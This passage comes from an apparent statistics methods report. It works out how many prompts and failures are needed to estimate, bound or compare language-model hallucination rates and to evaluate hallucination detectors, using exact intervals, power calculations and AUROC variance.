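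The rule is too cautious when the question concerns a fixed set of outputs and the researcher has checked most of them. *Missing data as data* makes this point about burglary reports, where finding zero in nearly the whole population is much stronger evidence than finding zero in a tenth of it. For example, a researcher might check a random 900 of a company's 1,000 archived answers and find no failures. If the archive contained two failures, a sample of that size would miss both only about 1% of the time, so the researcher can be 95% confident that it contains at most one. Having checked most of the archive doesn't make the sample stronger evidence about the answers the model will give next month.

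### How far a clean result should change an opinion

Finding no failures can be consistent with a low failure rate without being strong evidence for it. Suppose the rate is either 1% or 0.1%. The chance of no failures in 100 prompts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, at the higher rate and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, at the lower. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours the lower rate over the higher, is therefore only 90.5/36.6, or about 2.5 to 1.

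A reader who initially considered rates of 0.1% and 1% equally plausible should now give 0.1% a probability of 71%. One who initially thought 1% was ten times as likely as 0.1% should still think it is about four times as likely.

Finding no hallucinations in 1,000 prompts, by contrast, favours a rate of 0.1% over 1% by about 8,500 to 1, because the ratio for 100 prompts is raised to the tenth power. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues calculate that, at a rate of 1%, the chance of this result is about 1 in 23,000.

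When a study finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how many it should have found. If the failure rate is 1%, a sample of 100 prompts should contain one failure on average, and could easily contain none by chance. A sample of 1,000 should contain ten, and is very unlikely to contain none. But 1,000 prompts without a failure favour a rate of 0.01% over 0.1% by only 2.5 to 1, because even at 0.1% the sample should contain only one failure. A study large enough to test one failure rate can therefore be nearly useless for testing a rate ten times lower.

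The likelihood ratio compares two rates, but a researcher usually has to consider the whole range. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the study, and updates it with the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that after a zero count the result depends heavily on the prior, even among priors meant to be neutral. Its example is a new contrast agent for X-rays that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, and so does a prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, the limit works out to about 1.1%, and other priors in the same family can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

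Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they use a prior with that average and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 cases without a serious reaction, the upper limit falls to 0.11%. Most of that precision comes from the prior. This is reasonable for a drug with a long-studied predecessor, but hallucination rates vary so much between tasks that a prior borrowed from another benchmark could determine the result regardless of the data. A researcher who uses one should also report the result without it.

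They also warn against using the upper limit as an estimate. In a screening programme for newborns, about 13,000 babies had tested negative for a rare metabolic disorder when one author's daughter became the first to test positive. The rule of three put the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Because this limit overstated the false-positive rate, using it gave the child less than a 2% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% using the average rate from their Bayesian analysis. Similarly, if a judge raised no false alarms in calibration, a researcher who used the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would underestimate how many of its flags were real.

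### Intervals for a handful of failures

The exact interval extends the reasoning behind the rule of three to any number of failures. Its upper end is the failure rate at which a study would find as few failures as it did, or fewer, only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the rate at which the study would find as many, or more, only 2.5% of the time. With no failures, the upper end is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because the rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end, while the exact interval splits it between the two ends.

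The usual alternative is the normal approximation, which takes the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. The table compares the two methods for 1,000 prompts (arithmetic).

| Failures in 1,000 prompts | Exact 95% interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0.37% | 0% to 0% |
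| 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% | −0.10% to 0.30% |
| 3 | 0.06% to 0.87% | −0.04% to 0.64% |
| 10 | 0.48% to 1.83% | 0.38% to 1.62% |

With no failures, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, which implies perfect certainty. With one or three failures, its interval includes negative rates and its upper end is far too low. With ten, it roughly agrees with the exact interval, which still includes both 0.5% and 1.8%.

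Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the normal approximation on simulated evaluations. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0% and 100%, generated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also did poorly.

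That shortfall looks mild because most of the simulated models failed often. By direct calculation, at a true failure rate of 1%, the normal interval for 100 prompts contains the true value only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such studies find no failures and the interval then shrinks to a single point at zero. Coverage is also 63% at a true rate of 0.1% with 1,000 prompts, well beyond the "few hundred datapoints" in the paper's full title. Bowyer and colleagues say they chose that wording to avoid implying a fixed cut-off. For rare failures, the number of failures is a much better guide to the interval's reliability than the number of prompts.

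They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an adjusted form of the normal approximation that never collapses to zero width. They consider the exact interval too wide, since it contains the true value more often than its stated confidence level. For very rare failures, though, the extra width is worth having. One failure in 1,000 gives a Wilson interval that starts at about 0.018%. If the true rate were 0.017%, about 16% of studies this size would find at least one failure, and all their Wilson intervals would miss the true rate. The exact interval avoids this problem because it contains the true rate at least as often as its confidence level states, however rare the failure.

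### The smallest total that can show a difference

Comparing two models, or one model under two conditions, requires even more failures. Suppose two models have the same failure rate and a researcher gives each the same number of prompts. Each failure is then equally likely to come from either model. If the study contains k failures, the chance that they all come from the same model is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is the two-sided p-value for the most lopsided result possible.

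If two models are equally likely to fail, the chance that all the failures come from the same model is 6.25% with five failures and 3.1% with six. A study with five or fewer failures therefore can't reach p < 0.05, however the failures divide between the models. Running more prompts helps only if it produces more failures. The top two models in *HALC-Bench* had only about four failures between them, so no split could have shown a significant difference.

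The coin-toss calculation gives nearly the same result as Fisher's exact test when the groups are large. With fewer than 25 prompts per group, a split of five failures to none can just reach significance under Fisher's test, but the model that failed would then have done so on more than a fifth of its prompts, too often to count as rare.

Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too conservative for small samples and prefer a Bayesian comparison. With their uniform prior and large groups, if one model fails five times and the other never does, the probability that the first is worse is 98.4%, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero (calculated here). Their method thus lowers the minimum from six failures to five, and four are too few by either method. However, if the two models were equally good, all five failures would still come from one of them in 6.25% of studies with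 five failures in total.

With six failures in total, the difference between the models is statistically significant only if all six come from one model. The next table gives, for each of several totals, the most even split that is still significant. Its last column gives the chance of a significant result if one model fails twice as often as the other, so that each failure has a two-thirds chance of coming from the worse model.

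| Total failures | Least lopsided significant split | p-value | Chance of significance at a true ratio of 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 9% |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 0.039 | 14% |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 0.039 | 18% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.041 | 30% |
| 42 | 28 to 14 | 0.044 | 57% |

When two groups of at least 50 prompts each produce 12 or fewer failures in total, the difference between them is significant only if one group has at least five times as many failures as the other. If one group has exactly twice as many, the difference is not significant until the total reaches 42.

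### Why significant differences come out too large

These thresholds distort published results. If one model's true failure rate is twice another's, a study with 12 failures can reach statistical significance only if it overstates the difference. Estimates closer to the true ratio count as inconclusive and may never be published.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this distortion with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the estimates that reach significance divided by the true effect. For normally distributed estimates, the ratio is 1.12 when power is 80%, but it starts to become a problem when power falls below 50%.

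Gelman and Carlin give the example of a 2013 study that reported a difference of 17 percentage points in voting preference between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. The standard error was 8.1 points. They judged 2 points to be near the upper end of what was plausible, because other research had found that voters change their minds little during a campaign. With a true difference of 2 points, the study's power was 6%, and a statistically significant estimate would overstate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average. It would also have a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction.

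Suppose two models hallucinate on 2% and 1% of prompts, and a researcher gives 400 prompts to each. The expected counts are eight and four. If the study contains exactly 12 failures, the smallest significant split is ten to two, or 2.5% against 0.5%. The researcher would then report a fivefold ratio instead of the true twofold one, and a difference of 2 percentage points instead of 1. Averaged over all significant results with 12 failures, the difference is about 2.2 points. A significant result is much less likely to favour the wrong model here than in the voting study, since only about 0.3% of them would do so.

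Gelman and Carlin call it a misconception that a significant result is especially convincing when it comes from a small study, which was less likely to find one. A researcher who uses the inflated estimate to plan the next study may make that study too small. A repeat that produced 17 failures would detect a true fivefold ratio 86% of the time, but a true twofold ratio only 28% of the time (arithmetic), so it would probably miss a real twofold difference. In other cases there is no difference to find, as with a 2,000-prompt pilot whose effect vanished (see the section on pre-registration).

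Some statisticians object to using the exaggeration ratio. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens and colleagues accept that selecting significant results inflates estimated effects, but they argue the ratio helps little with designing a study or interpreting its results. One alternative they prefer is the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would reach significance. In a reply published with Lakens's *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025), Gelman said the main purpose of the Type S and Type M measures was to understand selection on significance. He rarely uses them in his own applied work because he rarely selects results that way, though he still recommends them to others.

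For rare failures, the dispute makes little practical difference. Calculating the exaggeration ratio requires a guess at the true effect, and a researcher studying a new kind of hallucination may have no good basis for one. The researcher can instead calculate the critical effect size, the smallest observed difference that would be significant, without guessing. With 12 failures it is a ratio of five to one, so anyone who doubts that the models differ that much should also expect a significant result to be inflated. The inflation disappears if researchers publish every comparison regardless of its p-value, because overestimates and underestimates then balance out on average.

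### What a single failure can prove

A study does not always need dozens of failures, because one is sometimes decisive. If a developer says that a legal assistant never cites invented cases, one verified invented case refutes the claim. This requires no power calculation, and another 10,000 clean answers would not change the result. A study can also stop after one failure when the harm is so serious that the decision depends only on whether the failure can happen at all.

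One failure can also be strong evidence against a very low claimed rate. If a developer promises no more than one hallucination in 10,000 answers and the promise is true, a random sample of 200 answers has at most a 2% chance of containing a hallucination. A single hallucination in 200 answers is enough to reject any claimed rate below about 1 in 3,900 at the 5% level.

A small study provides very little information about how often a rare hallucination occurs. If a model fails once in 200 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 0.013% to 2.8%, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower. A company using that model to answer a million questions a month could expect anywhere from about 130 to 28,000 such failures.

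Even this wide interval is valid only if the researcher chose the 200 prompts before seeing the answers. A failure that a user posts online comes with no count of the answers without a failure, and a failure found by searching for weak spots comes from prompts that ordinary users may never write. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with side effects that doctors and patients report after a medicine goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against calculating frequencies from such reports. Under that guidance, companies should instead apply the rule of three to the patients they studied, even though the result can overstate how common a side effect is.

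A claim based on one failure also depends on one label. If the checker mistook a real but obscure court case for an invented one, correcting the label leaves 200 clean answers and no evidence that the model hallucinates.

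## How many episodes a claim about the failure rate needs

One verified failure can prove that a model hallucinates, but a claim about how often it does so usually needs more failures. The simplest way to estimate how many prompts a study needs is to divide the number of failures the claim requires by the expected failure rate. A claim that needs 70 failures takes about 7,000 prompts at a rate of 1%, and 70,000 at 0.1%.

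Simulations in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) support planning in this order. When the number of rare events was fixed, adding ordinary observations did not raise the power of tests for a relationship between a variable and the event. The power of two common correlation tests stayed between 50% and 60%. With 500 events, every test had 100% power.

The calculations in this section assume that prompts are independent, that the model answers each prompt once and that every label is correct. If failures cluster, the researcher should multiply the number of answers by the design effect.

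### Seeing at least one failure

By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a study needs about 3/p prompts for a 95% chance of at least one failure, where p is the failure rate. At a rate of 1%, that is 299 prompts. The study should therefore be large enough that the expected number of failures is about three.

A researcher who doesn't want the claim to depend on a single label can plan to observe more than one failure. At a failure rate of 1%, 473 prompts give a 95% chance of at least two failures, and 773 give a 95% chance of at least four.

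### Estimating the rate

Because the relative error is about 1/√k for k failures, the 95% margin is about 1.96/√k. For a margin of 20% of the rate itself,

1.96/√k = 0.2

k = (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96

Measuring a failure rate of 1% to within 20% of its value, or about 0.2 percentage points, takes about 9,500 prompts. The exact interval is slightly lopsided, from 19% below the measured rate to 22% above it. Halving the margin to 10% quadruples the number of failures needed, from 96 to 384.

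*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same calculation in terms of prompts. Measuring a failure rate p with a standard error ε takes about p/ε² prompts. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and a standard error of 1 in a million, that is about ten million prompts, of which about 100 would produce failures. This is almost the same number of failures as above, because a standard error of 10% of the rate means a 95% margin of about 20%.

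Researchers often set the margin of error in percentage points, which can make an estimate seem more precise than it is when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, a margin of one point takes only about 380 prompts, but that margin is as large as the rate itself, and the prompts would produce only about four failures.

### Showing that the rate is below a limit

Suppose a company will release a model only if its hallucination rate is below 1%. The researcher needs a pass-or-fail plan, which fixes the number of prompts, n, and the largest number of failures that still counts as a pass, c. The plan should rarely pass a model that is at the limit, and it should usually pass one that is comfortably below it. If "comfortably below" means a true rate of 0.5%, the two conditions are:

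P(at most c failures in n prompts, at a rate of 1%) ≤ 5%

P(at most c failures in n prompts, at a rate of 0.5%) ≥ 80%

The smallest plan that meets both requirements has 1,941 prompts and allows up to 12 failures. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would fail about ten times on average. The next table compares this plan with smaller ones, using exact binomial calculations. Under all five plans, a model with a true rate of 1% passes no more than 5% of the time.

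| Failures allowed | Prompts | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
| 6 | 1,182 | 62% | over 99% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% | over 99% |

The plan with 299 prompts is the smallest, but a model whose true rate is half the 1% limit would fail it 78% of the time. The plan makes more sense when the researcher expects the true rate to be far below the limit. Even then, 473 prompts with one allowed failure would be a better choice for a model with a true rate of 0.1%. The number of prompts needed rises steeply as the true rate approaches the limit, and showing that a rate of 0.8% is below 1% takes roughly 14,000.

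The researcher has to choose the plan before seeing the results. Someone who starts with the 299-prompt plan, finds one failure and then switches to the 473-prompt plan gives a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit two chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

Most existing test suites are large enough for the smallest plan at a limit of 1%, but not at lower limits. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight suites that test models for harmful outputs. Seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100, short of the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 0.1%. The paper mainly covers the risk of certifying unsafe models by mistake, but suites of this size are also likely to reject safe ones. StrongREJECT, one of the eight, has 313 prompts, so a model with a true rate of 0.5%, below the 1% limit, would pass without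 a failure only 21% of the time (arithmetic).

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns object detection by laser sensors, explains that the zero-failure number, here 299, is a minimum for any test that is valid whatever the distribution of failures and never treats fewer failures as weaker evidence. Any failure raises the number of prompts needed. Showing that a model has exceeded the limit can take far fewer prompts. For example, three failures in 50 prompts are enough to reject a claimed rate of 1%, with a p-value of 0.014.

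Researchers need fewer tests if they can prove that some runs cannot fail. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a program fails at most once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof rules out failures in all but a share w of runs, the number of tests needed falls by a factor of 1/w. Similarly, an AI legal assistant can invent a court case only in an answer that cites one. If 10% of its answers cite cases, showing that fewer than 1% of all answers contain an invented case means showing that fewer than 10% of the answers with citations do. A researcher who tests only answers with citations needs 29 without an invented case, instead of 299 when testing answers of any kind.

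Labelling errors increase the number of outputs needed. The judge from the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, would flag 2.88% of outputs from a model with a true rate of 1%, and 2.44% from a model with a true rate of 0.5%. Telling those two percentages apart takes about 8,500 outputs, more than four times as many as with perfect labels, even if the researcher knows the judge's error rates exactly. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test for cases where those rates have to be estimated. The test combines a large set of outputs labelled by a judge with a small set labelled by people, and it limits the risk of certifying an unreliable model.

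### Comparing two rates

Suppose a researcher gives n₁ prompts to model A, with failure rate p₁, and n₂ prompts to model B, with failure rate p₂. When failures are rare, the two counts closely follow Poisson distributions, the standard model for counts of rare events, with means a = n₁p₁ and b = n₂p₂. The total then follows a Poisson distribution with mean a + b. The probability that x of k failures come from model A is the probability of x failures from A and k − x from B, divided by the probability of k in total:

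[e⁻ᵃ aˣ / x!] × [e⁻ᵇ bᵏ⁻ˣ / (k − x)!] ÷ [e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ (a + b)ᵏ / k!]

The exponential terms cancel, which leaves a binomial distribution with k trials, where each failure comes from model A with probability

π = a / (a + b)

If the models have the same failure rate, π equals model A's share of the prompts. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) uses this to replace a comparison of two unknown rates with a test of whether one proportion equals a known value. When both models get the same number of prompts, this is the coin-toss test from the previous section. The base rate no longer matters, so the evidence for a difference depends only on how the failures are split between the models.

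The two groups of prompts don't have to be the same size. Suppose an old model failed 17 times in 10,000 prompts and a new one fails five times in 1,000. The new model received one in 11 of the prompts, so if the failure rates were the same, we would expect it to produce about two of the 22 failures. The chance of it producing five or more is 4.4%, so the new model's failure rate is barely significantly higher in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

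With equal groups, if one model fails r times as often as the other, π = r/(r + 1). The number of failures needed for 80% power with a two-sided 5% test is approximately

k = [1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(π(1 − π))]² / (π − ½)²

For a twofold difference, π is 2/3 and the formula gives

k = (0.98 + 0.84 × 0.471)² / (0.167)² ≈ 68

These 68 failures are the total for both models. Detecting a threefold difference in failure rate takes about 29 failures in total, and detecting a 1.5-fold difference takes about 194.

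The formula is approximate, and exact calculation shows that slightly more failures are needed. With exactly 68 failures, the coin-toss test detects a twofold difference 77% of the time. Its power first reaches 80% at 72 failures for a twofold difference and at 30 for a threefold difference.

The total number of failures also varies between studies, so the researcher should plan for an average of about 70 instead of 68. At failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, each pair of prompts, one per model, produces 0.015 failures on average, so 70 failures require roughly 4,700 prompts per model. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the same number. The exact test requires about 5,000.

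In the study by Kim and colleagues, two models had estimated failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614% on variations of a school mathematics problem. Calculating from these rates, detecting a difference of that size with ordinary random sampling would take about 50,000 prompts per model, which would produce only about 43 failures across both models.

Comparing more than two models requires still more episodes. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compares how often models invent software package names, testing ten pairs of models with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest of the ten p-values to be at most 0.005 instead of 0.05. At that level, detecting a twofold difference takes about 117 failures, or about 8,000 prompts per model at rates of 1% and 0.5%. Refusals also increase the number of prompts needed. In the same study, the share of requests that produced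 no usable code ranged from 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting. At the higher share, collecting 4,700 usable answers would take nearly 6,900 prompts.

### When the same prompts help

Researchers usually give both models the same prompts, which allows a paired comparison. McNemar's test, the usual method, ignores the prompts on which both models fail or both succeed. It uses only the discordant pairs, where one model fails and the other doesn't. If model A alone fails on b prompts and model B alone fails on c, the exact p-value, as given in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), is

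P = min{1, 2 × Pr[Binomial(b + c, ½) ≤ min(b, c)]}

This is the coin-toss test again, applied to the discordant pairs instead of all failures. The minimum of six therefore still holds.

Pairing helps only if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. Suppose model A fails on 1% of prompts and model B on 0.5%.

| Overlap between the models' failures | Only A fails | Only B fails | Prompts needed for 80% power |
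|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | about 1% | about 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| Half of B's failures are on prompts where A also fails | 0.75% | 0.25% | about 3,000 |
| All of B's failures are on prompts where A also fails | 0.5% | 0% | about 1,600 |

If the two models' failures are unrelated, both fail on only about one prompt in 20,000, so pairing removes almost no failures from the comparison. If A also fails on half of the prompts that B fails, the twofold difference in failure rates becomes a threefold difference among the discordant pairs (prompts that only one model fails), which is easier to detect. If A fails on every prompt that B fails, all the discordant pairs are failures by A, and the study only has to be large enough to make six such pairs likely.

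Two versions of one model, or one model with and without web search, probably share more failures than two unrelated models. But overlap also requires each model to behave consistently. *Calculation and rejection diverge* reports retests in which Opus 5 gave the same verdict on only 11 of 18 items and Gemini on 15 of 18, although their overall rates stayed within the first run's intervals. A pilot with few failures can't measure the overlap, so it is safer to assume none when planning a study. The power function in Chandrahas's library lets a researcher vary the share of questions on which the models' results are linked.

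Many paired studies are large enough for their own purposes but too small to detect differences in rare failures. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) tested models on the same 240 samples and found significant differences between every pair of models in the most easily detected type of numerical hallucination. If two of the models had failed on 1% and 0.5% of samples, they would have produced only about 3.6 failures in total, too few for a significant difference.

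Standardised effect sizes can hide this problem. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) measured whether models properly escalated conversations that contained a risk. It set its sample at 197 conversations per model, for 80% power to detect an effect of 0.20 on Cohen's h, a scale for differences between proportions. An effect of 0.20 can mean a difference between 50% and 60%, or between 1% and 4%. At the lower rates, 197 conversations per model would produce about ten failures in total if the models never failed on the same conversation. Each failure would then form a discordant pair, in which one model fails and the other does not. With ten such pairs, at least nine of the failures must come from the same model for significance, which would happen only 38% of the time (own calculation). A researcher studying rare hallucinations should therefore state the two rates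 being compared and calculate the expected number of failures.

### Planning by precision or by power

The requirement of 96 failures came from the desired width of a confidence interval, and the requirement of 68 came from power. Statisticians disagree about which is the better basis for planning. Rothman and Greenland (2018), in *Planning Study Size Based on Precision Rather Than Power*, object that power ties study size to hypothesis testing, and give formulas for the sample size needed to get a confidence interval of a desired width.

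Bland (2009), in *The tyranny of power*, argued that it is inconsistent for medical journals to insist on confidence intervals in the results while researchers plan their samples around significance tests. He also described some researchers who work out what difference their available sample could detect and then claim that this was the difference they wanted to find. Researchers could easily do the same in a hallucination study with a fixed budget for checking.

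Planning for precision rather than power has a clear advantage when the question is how large a difference is. Kelley, Maxwell and Rausch (2003) give an example of a study with 128 participants and enough power to detect a medium-sized effect. Its 95% interval excluded zero, but ran from below the conventional value for a small effect to above the value for a large one. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives the general rule that a study with 80% power to detect a given difference has a margin of error of about 0.7 times that difference. For the comparison of 1% with 0.5%, the margin is about 0.35 percentage points, so a typical interval would run from 0.15 to 0.85 points. Readers could conclude that one model hallucinates more often, but not whether the gap is small or large.

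Metcalfe (2011), in *Holding onto power*, replied to Bland that the two calculations are much the same, except that Bland's makes no allowance for bad luck. If the sample is just large enough for the interval to exclude an unimportant difference when the estimate is exactly right, the estimate will fall on the wrong side of the truth about half the time, so the power is only 50%. Metcalfe also pointed out that the researcher still has to decide what difference would matter, and must also guess the likely true effect.

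*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on testing AI systems, first puts an interval of half-width d around the measured failure rate and counts the test as evidence of quality if the measured rate is more than d below the limit. For the release decision above, with a limit of 1%, a true rate of 0.5% and d set at 0.5 percentage points, the sample size is 1.96² × 0.005 / 0.005², or about 768 prompts. The model passes only if it fails three times or fewer, which happens 47% of the time (calculated for this report). The paper then specifies both error rates, as the plan with 1,941 prompts does.

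Rothman and Greenland's own methods can include such an allowance. *Introduction to Precisely* (Barrett, 2021), a guide to software based on their work, reproduces an example in which both groups have a true rate of 1%. The study needs 4,374 people per group to have a 90% probability that the upper limit of the interval for the ratio of the rates is at most 2. In *upper_limit.R*, the code behind this example, that probability has the same place in the formula as power would. Lowering the probability to 80% reduces the sample to about 3,270 per group, or about 65 failures in total, close to the 68 needed to detect a twofold difference. At 50%, which amounts to no allowance, the total is 32 failures.

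A researcher publishing a hallucination rate should plan for the width of the interval relative to the rate. If the goal is to approve or reject a model, the researcher should plan for power, so as to limit the risk of error in either decision. A comparison often needs both calculations, and the study should then use the larger sample size. For proportions of 30% and 40%, the University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Precision-Based Sample Size Calculations* gives 477 per group for detecting the difference and about 692 for estimating it to within five percentage points.

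Neither calculation should stop a researcher from using data that already exist. In *Causal analyses of existing databases*, Hernán (2021) criticises rules that block observational studies with low expected power, because several imprecise estimates of something important are better than none. In *A few things to consider*, Campbell, de Jong and colleagues agree with the sentiment but warn that researchers often report the results of small observational studies selectively. A company with 2,000 archived conversations could reasonably measure hallucinations in them, even if it expects to find very few, provided it commits to publishing the result.

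### Failures and prompts for each claim

The table gives the number of prompts needed at three base rates. For the limit, the base rate is the limit, and the model's true rate is assumed to be half of it. For comparisons, the base rate is the higher of the two rates. The figures for seeing a failure and for the limit come from exact binomial calculations. The other figures use standard large-sample formulas, and the exact test for comparing two models needs roughly a tenth more prompts than shown.

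| Claim | Expected failures | Prompts at 10% | Prompts at 1% | Prompts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model hallucinates at all (95% chance of seeing a failure) | 3 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| The rate is known to within ±20% of itself | 86 to 96 | 860 | 9,500 | 96,000 |
| The rate is below the limit (80% power) | 9 to 10 | 179, with up to 11 failures allowed | 1,941, with up to 12 allowed | 19,439, with up to 12 allowed |
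| One model fails twice as often as another (80% power) | 65 to 71 in total | 435 per model | 4,700 per model | 47,000 per model |
| One model fails three times as often as another (80% power) | 29 to 31 in total | 220 per model | 2,300 per model | 23,500 per model |

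## How many episodes a claim about a hallucination detector needs

At a base rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to show that a model hallucinates, but they produce only about three hallucinations. A researcher testing a detector would have to estimate its sensitivity from those three. In detector studies, as in rate studies, researchers should therefore decide how many hallucinations they need before choosing the number of prompts. The sample sizes and intervals below are calculated for this report unless a source is named, and they assume that hallucinations are independent and correctly labelled.

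### Estimating sensitivity

If a detector catches 16 of 20 hallucinations, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. The detector might miss as few as 6% of hallucinations or as many as 44%.

With k hallucinations and a true sensitivity S, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/k). For a margin of 10 percentage points at a sensitivity of 80%,

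k = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62

If a detector catches about 80% of hallucinations, estimating that sensitivity to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 62 hallucinations. Estimating it to within 5 points takes about 246. At a base rate of 1%, finding 62 hallucinations requires checking about 6,200 outputs. The same sample is large enough to estimate a specificity of 98% to within about 0.4 points.

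Sometimes the researcher only needs to show that sensitivity is above a minimum. If the detector catches every hallucination in the sample, the rule of three applies to its misses. Catching 29 out of 29 rules out a sensitivity below 90%, and 59 out of 59 rules out one below 95%. But a detector with a true sensitivity of 95% would catch all 29 only 23% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that this detector's sensitivity is above 90%, the researcher needs 179 hallucinations and can allow up to 11 misses. The same numbers apply when showing that a failure rate of 5% is below a limit of 10%.

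If the detector produces a score, the researcher also has to choose the threshold above which it flags an output, and should do so without using the test hallucinations. Suppose the researcher lowers the threshold until the detector catches all five hallucinations in the test sample. The estimated sensitivity is 100%, but the detector will miss one in six new hallucinations on average, because a sixth hallucination is as likely as any of the first five to have the lowest score.

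### Estimating AUROC

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated output above a random sound one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the share of sound outputs that the detector scores below a hallucination, averaged over all the hallucinations. More sound outputs make each hallucination's share more precise, but the average still covers only as many values as there are hallucinations, so adding sound outputs improves the estimate only up to a point.

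Hanley and McNeil published the standard formula for the variance in 1982. For k hallucinated outputs, m sound outputs and a true AUROC of A, it is

[A(1 − A) + (k − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (k × m)

Q₁ is the probability that two random hallucinations both score above the same sound output, and Q₂ is the probability that one random hallucination scores above two sound outputs. Hanley and McNeil approximated them as A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A). As m grows, the first two terms shrink to nothing after division by k × m, and the variance approaches

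(2A²/(1 + A) − A²) / k

When A is 0.8, the part in brackets is 1.28/1.8 − 0.64, or 0.071. With 20 hallucinations, the standard error is √(0.071/20) = 0.060 and the 95% margin is about 0.12. The table gives the margin for other numbers of hallucinations, and the exact interval for a detector that catches 80% of them.

| Hallucinations | Margin on an AUROC of 0.8 | Interval for a sensitivity of 80% |
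|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.17 | 44% to 97% |
| 20 | ±0.12 | 56% to 94% |
| 50 | ±0.07 | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | ±0.05 | 71% to 87% |

These AUROC margins are for unlimited sound outputs, but a few hundred give nearly the same margins. With 20 hallucinations, the margin is 0.120 for 180 sound outputs and 0.117 for an unlimited number.

Showing that a detector beats chance takes fewer hallucinations. Let V(A) stand for 2A²/(1 + A) − A². For 80% power with a two-sided 5% test,

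k = [1.96 × √V(0.5) + 0.84 × √V(A)]² / (A − 0.5)²

If the true AUROC is 0.7, V(0.5) is 0.083 and V(0.7) is 0.086, so

k = (1.96 × 0.289 + 0.84 × 0.294)² / 0.2² ≈ 17

The number rises to 67 at a true AUROC of 0.6 and to about 266 at 0.55. But a detector can beat chance and still perform poorly. At an AUROC of 0.6, it ranks a hallucination above a sound output only three times in five.

### Beating another detector

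Suppose two detectors score the same outputs and have true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75. They will probably find some of the same hallucinations easy, so their percentiles are correlated. If the correlation is r, the number of hallucinations needed for 80% power is about

k = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [V₁ + V₂ − 2r√(V₁V₂)] / (A₁ − A₂)²

Here V₁ is 0.0711 and V₂ is 0.0804. With a correlation of 0.5, the part in square brackets is 0.0759, and

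k = 7.84 × 0.0759 / 0.05² ≈ 238

By the same approximations, about seven hallucinations would be enough to show that the better detector beats chance. Showing that it beats the other detector takes about 34 times as many, though this number depends heavily on the correlation, as the next table shows.

| Correlation between percentiles | 0.80 against 0.70 | 0.80 against 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 124 | 475 |
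| 0.5 | 62 | 238 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 96 |

To compare two detectors' sensitivities, the researcher can use McNemar's test on the hallucinated outputs. Suppose detector A catches 80% of hallucinations and detector B catches 70%, with 15% caught only by A and 5% only by B. Detecting this three-to-one split takes about 29 hallucinations that only one detector catches. These make up 20% of all hallucinations, so the study needs about 145 hallucinations in total. It would need about 290 if the two detectors' successes were unrelated, and about 80 if A caught everything that B did.

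The following table converts these requirements into outputs to check.

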